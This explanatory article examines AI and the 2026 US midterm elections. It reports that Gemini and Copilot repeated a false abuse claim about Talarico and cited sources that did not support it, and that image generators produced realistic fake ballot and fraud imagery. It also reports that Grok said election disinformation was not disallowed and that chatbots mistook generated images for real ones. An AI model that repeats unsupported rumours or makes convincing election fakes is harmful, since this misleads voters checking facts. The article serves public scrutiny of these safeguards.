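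Nearly 24 hours after the video came out, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did Google's search summary, which cited pages that didn't mention it. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms the month before. Search engines have long had the same problem with data voids, which are questions that no reliable source has yet written about. But users can see when a page of search results is thin, while a chatbot's answer sounds much the same whether it has many sources or none.

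Nobody has reported how many voters asked a chatbot about Talarico that day, so the effect may have been tiny. Most of the 850,000 views probably had nothing to do with chatbots. But the case shows that a chatbot can repeat a rumour to people who are trying to check it. A chatbot that said there was little reliable information yet would not have harmed them.

### Fake images, and which company improved

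All six image generators that the Brennan Center tested in the spring produced fake election material. The results included a realistic person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive that never happened, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Two years earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that 41% of its tests of popular generators, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus, produced election disinformation. The two studies used different requests and tools, so they can't show whether refusals became more or less common. The pictures have become better, though. Norden noted that the text in them, which might have given a fake away a couple of years earlier, was now very convincing.

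The October retest found changes at three companies:

| Company | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Occasionally made realistic fakes, and versions of the product differed in what they refused | Consistently drew cartoons in reply to election fraud requests, or refused |
| Google (Gemini) | Put a visible watermark on its images | More realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
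| Meta (Meta AI) | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

The other generators had changed little. The title *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) overstates this result, since two of the six companies had become more permissive and one had clearly improved. OpenAI's change is the most useful finding, because a cartoon of a ballot thief still lets a teacher or satirist make a point but can't pass as a photograph. It also suggests that the weaker safeguards at other companies are a choice. During the tests, Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, replied that election disinformation wasn't among its disallowed activities.

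Restrictions on fakes of politicians had been loosening for some time. In October 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* reported that public figures used to be off limits in AI video and that platforms were making such videos normal.

Most chatbots failed the third part of the Brennan tests. They mistook AI images for real ones, including images they had generated themselves, and sometimes described real events that the pictures supposedly showed. Gemini did better once California's law was in force. It was the only chatbot the team found reading the metadata, and it told users that metadata was only one piece of evidence. Google also became more permissive about generating images.

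Companies dispute tests like these. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found chatbots making false statements about AI-generated images, OpenAI objected that the testers had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date and that the current website debunked the same claims. These objections are partly fair, because test results may be out of date within months. But improvements may not last either, and voters can't know which version of a safeguard was running on the day a fake was made.

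### OpenAI's report on invented journalists

AI companies can also look for abuse among their own users. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shut down two covert operations, one from Iran and one from Russia (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026). The Russian group ran a fake Latin American think tank that spread propaganda against Ukraine, partly through people who didn't know whom they were helping.

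The Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the operators typed their instructions in Persian and had ChatGPT check and revise articles and write the covering letters to editors. They then offered the articles to small and medium-sized online outlets around the world. Nearly 100 appeared in 12 outlets, according to Radio Farda's *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران*. In social media comments, the network portrayed the US as the aggressor and Iran as the victim, and suggested that Israel was an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

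The operation was small and didn't spread election rumours, but it is the clearest support so far for a 2023 prediction that language models would remove the clumsy English that used to expose foreign propagandists. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The method was old, however. Russian operatives placed articles under a false persona in 2016, and in 2020 they recruited real freelancers who didn't know who was paying them. AI saved the Iranians the cost of hiring good writers, but they still relied on the outlets to reach readers.

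The report covers only what somebody noticed. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT but not with a model running on their own computers, and outsiders can't check how many similar networks it missed. One of the seven names, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign on its platforms.

### Did safeguards keep the fakes small?

The Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse* attributes the negligible effect of AI disinformation in 2024 to a combination of laws, companies' self-regulation, campaign norms, voters' habits and the limits of the technology. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) gives more weight to company policies, which it says helped prevent harmful uses of AI. Its researchers interviewed 20 consultants, AI vendors and others, half before the election and half after, according to the Social Science Research Council.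 People like these know what campaigns decided not to do but much less about anonymous accounts, and vendors have a reason to speak well of the industry's rules.

Social networks probably did little to limit the spread of AI-generated election rumours. Labels were rare, and corrections usually arrived after most people had seen the post. In Canada, the AI images had few viewers, apparently mainly because the accounts that posted them had few followers. There is no sign that X limited their reach.

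Refusals by the generators are a more plausible explanation. OpenAI reported rejecting more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the 2024 US election. So there was some demand, although many of those users probably wanted a joke, and nobody knows how many got a similar picture elsewhere. The refusals can't explain the small number of AI fakes about ballots, since generators readily made election disinformation in tests that year. People who wanted to allege fraud had less need of AI fakes. Trump said repeatedly in speeches and interviews that immigrants were being brought in to vote, and by October more than half of Americans were worried about non-citizens voting, as Tuquero notes.

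It is less clear whether safeguards limited fabrications about candidates. Known spending on AI ads in American campaigns was tiny in 2024 and rose sharply in 2026, after the tools had improved and the companies had relaxed their rules. The rise suggests that the rules had held campaigns back, but better tools could also explain it, and most of the ads were open attacks by named sponsors. If safeguards matter a great deal, the spread of fakes should depend on how strict the tools are. If demand matters more, people who are refused an AI picture will use an old photo with a new caption, and almost as many people will see a falsehood.

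OpenAI's switch to cartoons offers a way to test whether refusing a request prevents a falsehood or only changes how somebody makes it. Many generated images carry marks that identify the tool, so researchers could count the election fakes traceable to each company before and after October 2026. If fakes from ChatGPT fell, with no matching rise in fakes from other tools or in miscaptioned photos, that would show that a refusal can prevent a falsehood.
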